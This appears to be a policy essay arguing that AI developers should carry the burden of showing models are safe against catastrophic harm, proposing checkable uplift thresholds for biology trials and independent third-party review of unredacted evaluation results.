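The developer should have to show that a model is safe enough, at least where the harm could be catastrophic. The developer controls the version without safeguards, knows how the model was trained, and profits from the release. Outsiders usually have a few weeks and limited access to test it. Anthropic recommends a similar rule for the whole industry, requiring a developer to make a "strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

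The objection is that nobody can prove a model harmless. Tests establish only a minimum level of ability, so critics could always demand another test. Safety rules can address this by requiring a specific result instead of certainty. Before a biology trial, for example, a developer could commit to keeping its restrictions unless the trial ruled out the model raising beginners' success rate by more than five percentage points. The right number is debatable, but setting one would give "significantly" a meaning that others could check.

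How a developer should treat conflicting results depends on which test found the danger. If a model completes a realistic harmful task, the developer should treat it as capable, even if its knowledge scores are low or it failed another functional test. If the model scores high on knowledge but people gain nothing from it in a trial, the trial should carry more weight than the scores only if it was large enough, used a current model with good elicitation, and involved the kind of people the threshold describes. Until a trial meets those conditions, the developer should keep the precaution in place. By that standard, OpenAI was right to keep Astra at High in biology despite the Cambridge result, which came from much older models.

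At present the developer also decides whether it has met the burden. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic requires an outside review only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request a review in other cases, but a disputed judgement about biology could still go without one.

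Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. These reviewers would need the unredacted results and a version of the model without safeguards, because if they see only the published scores, they cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test was poor.
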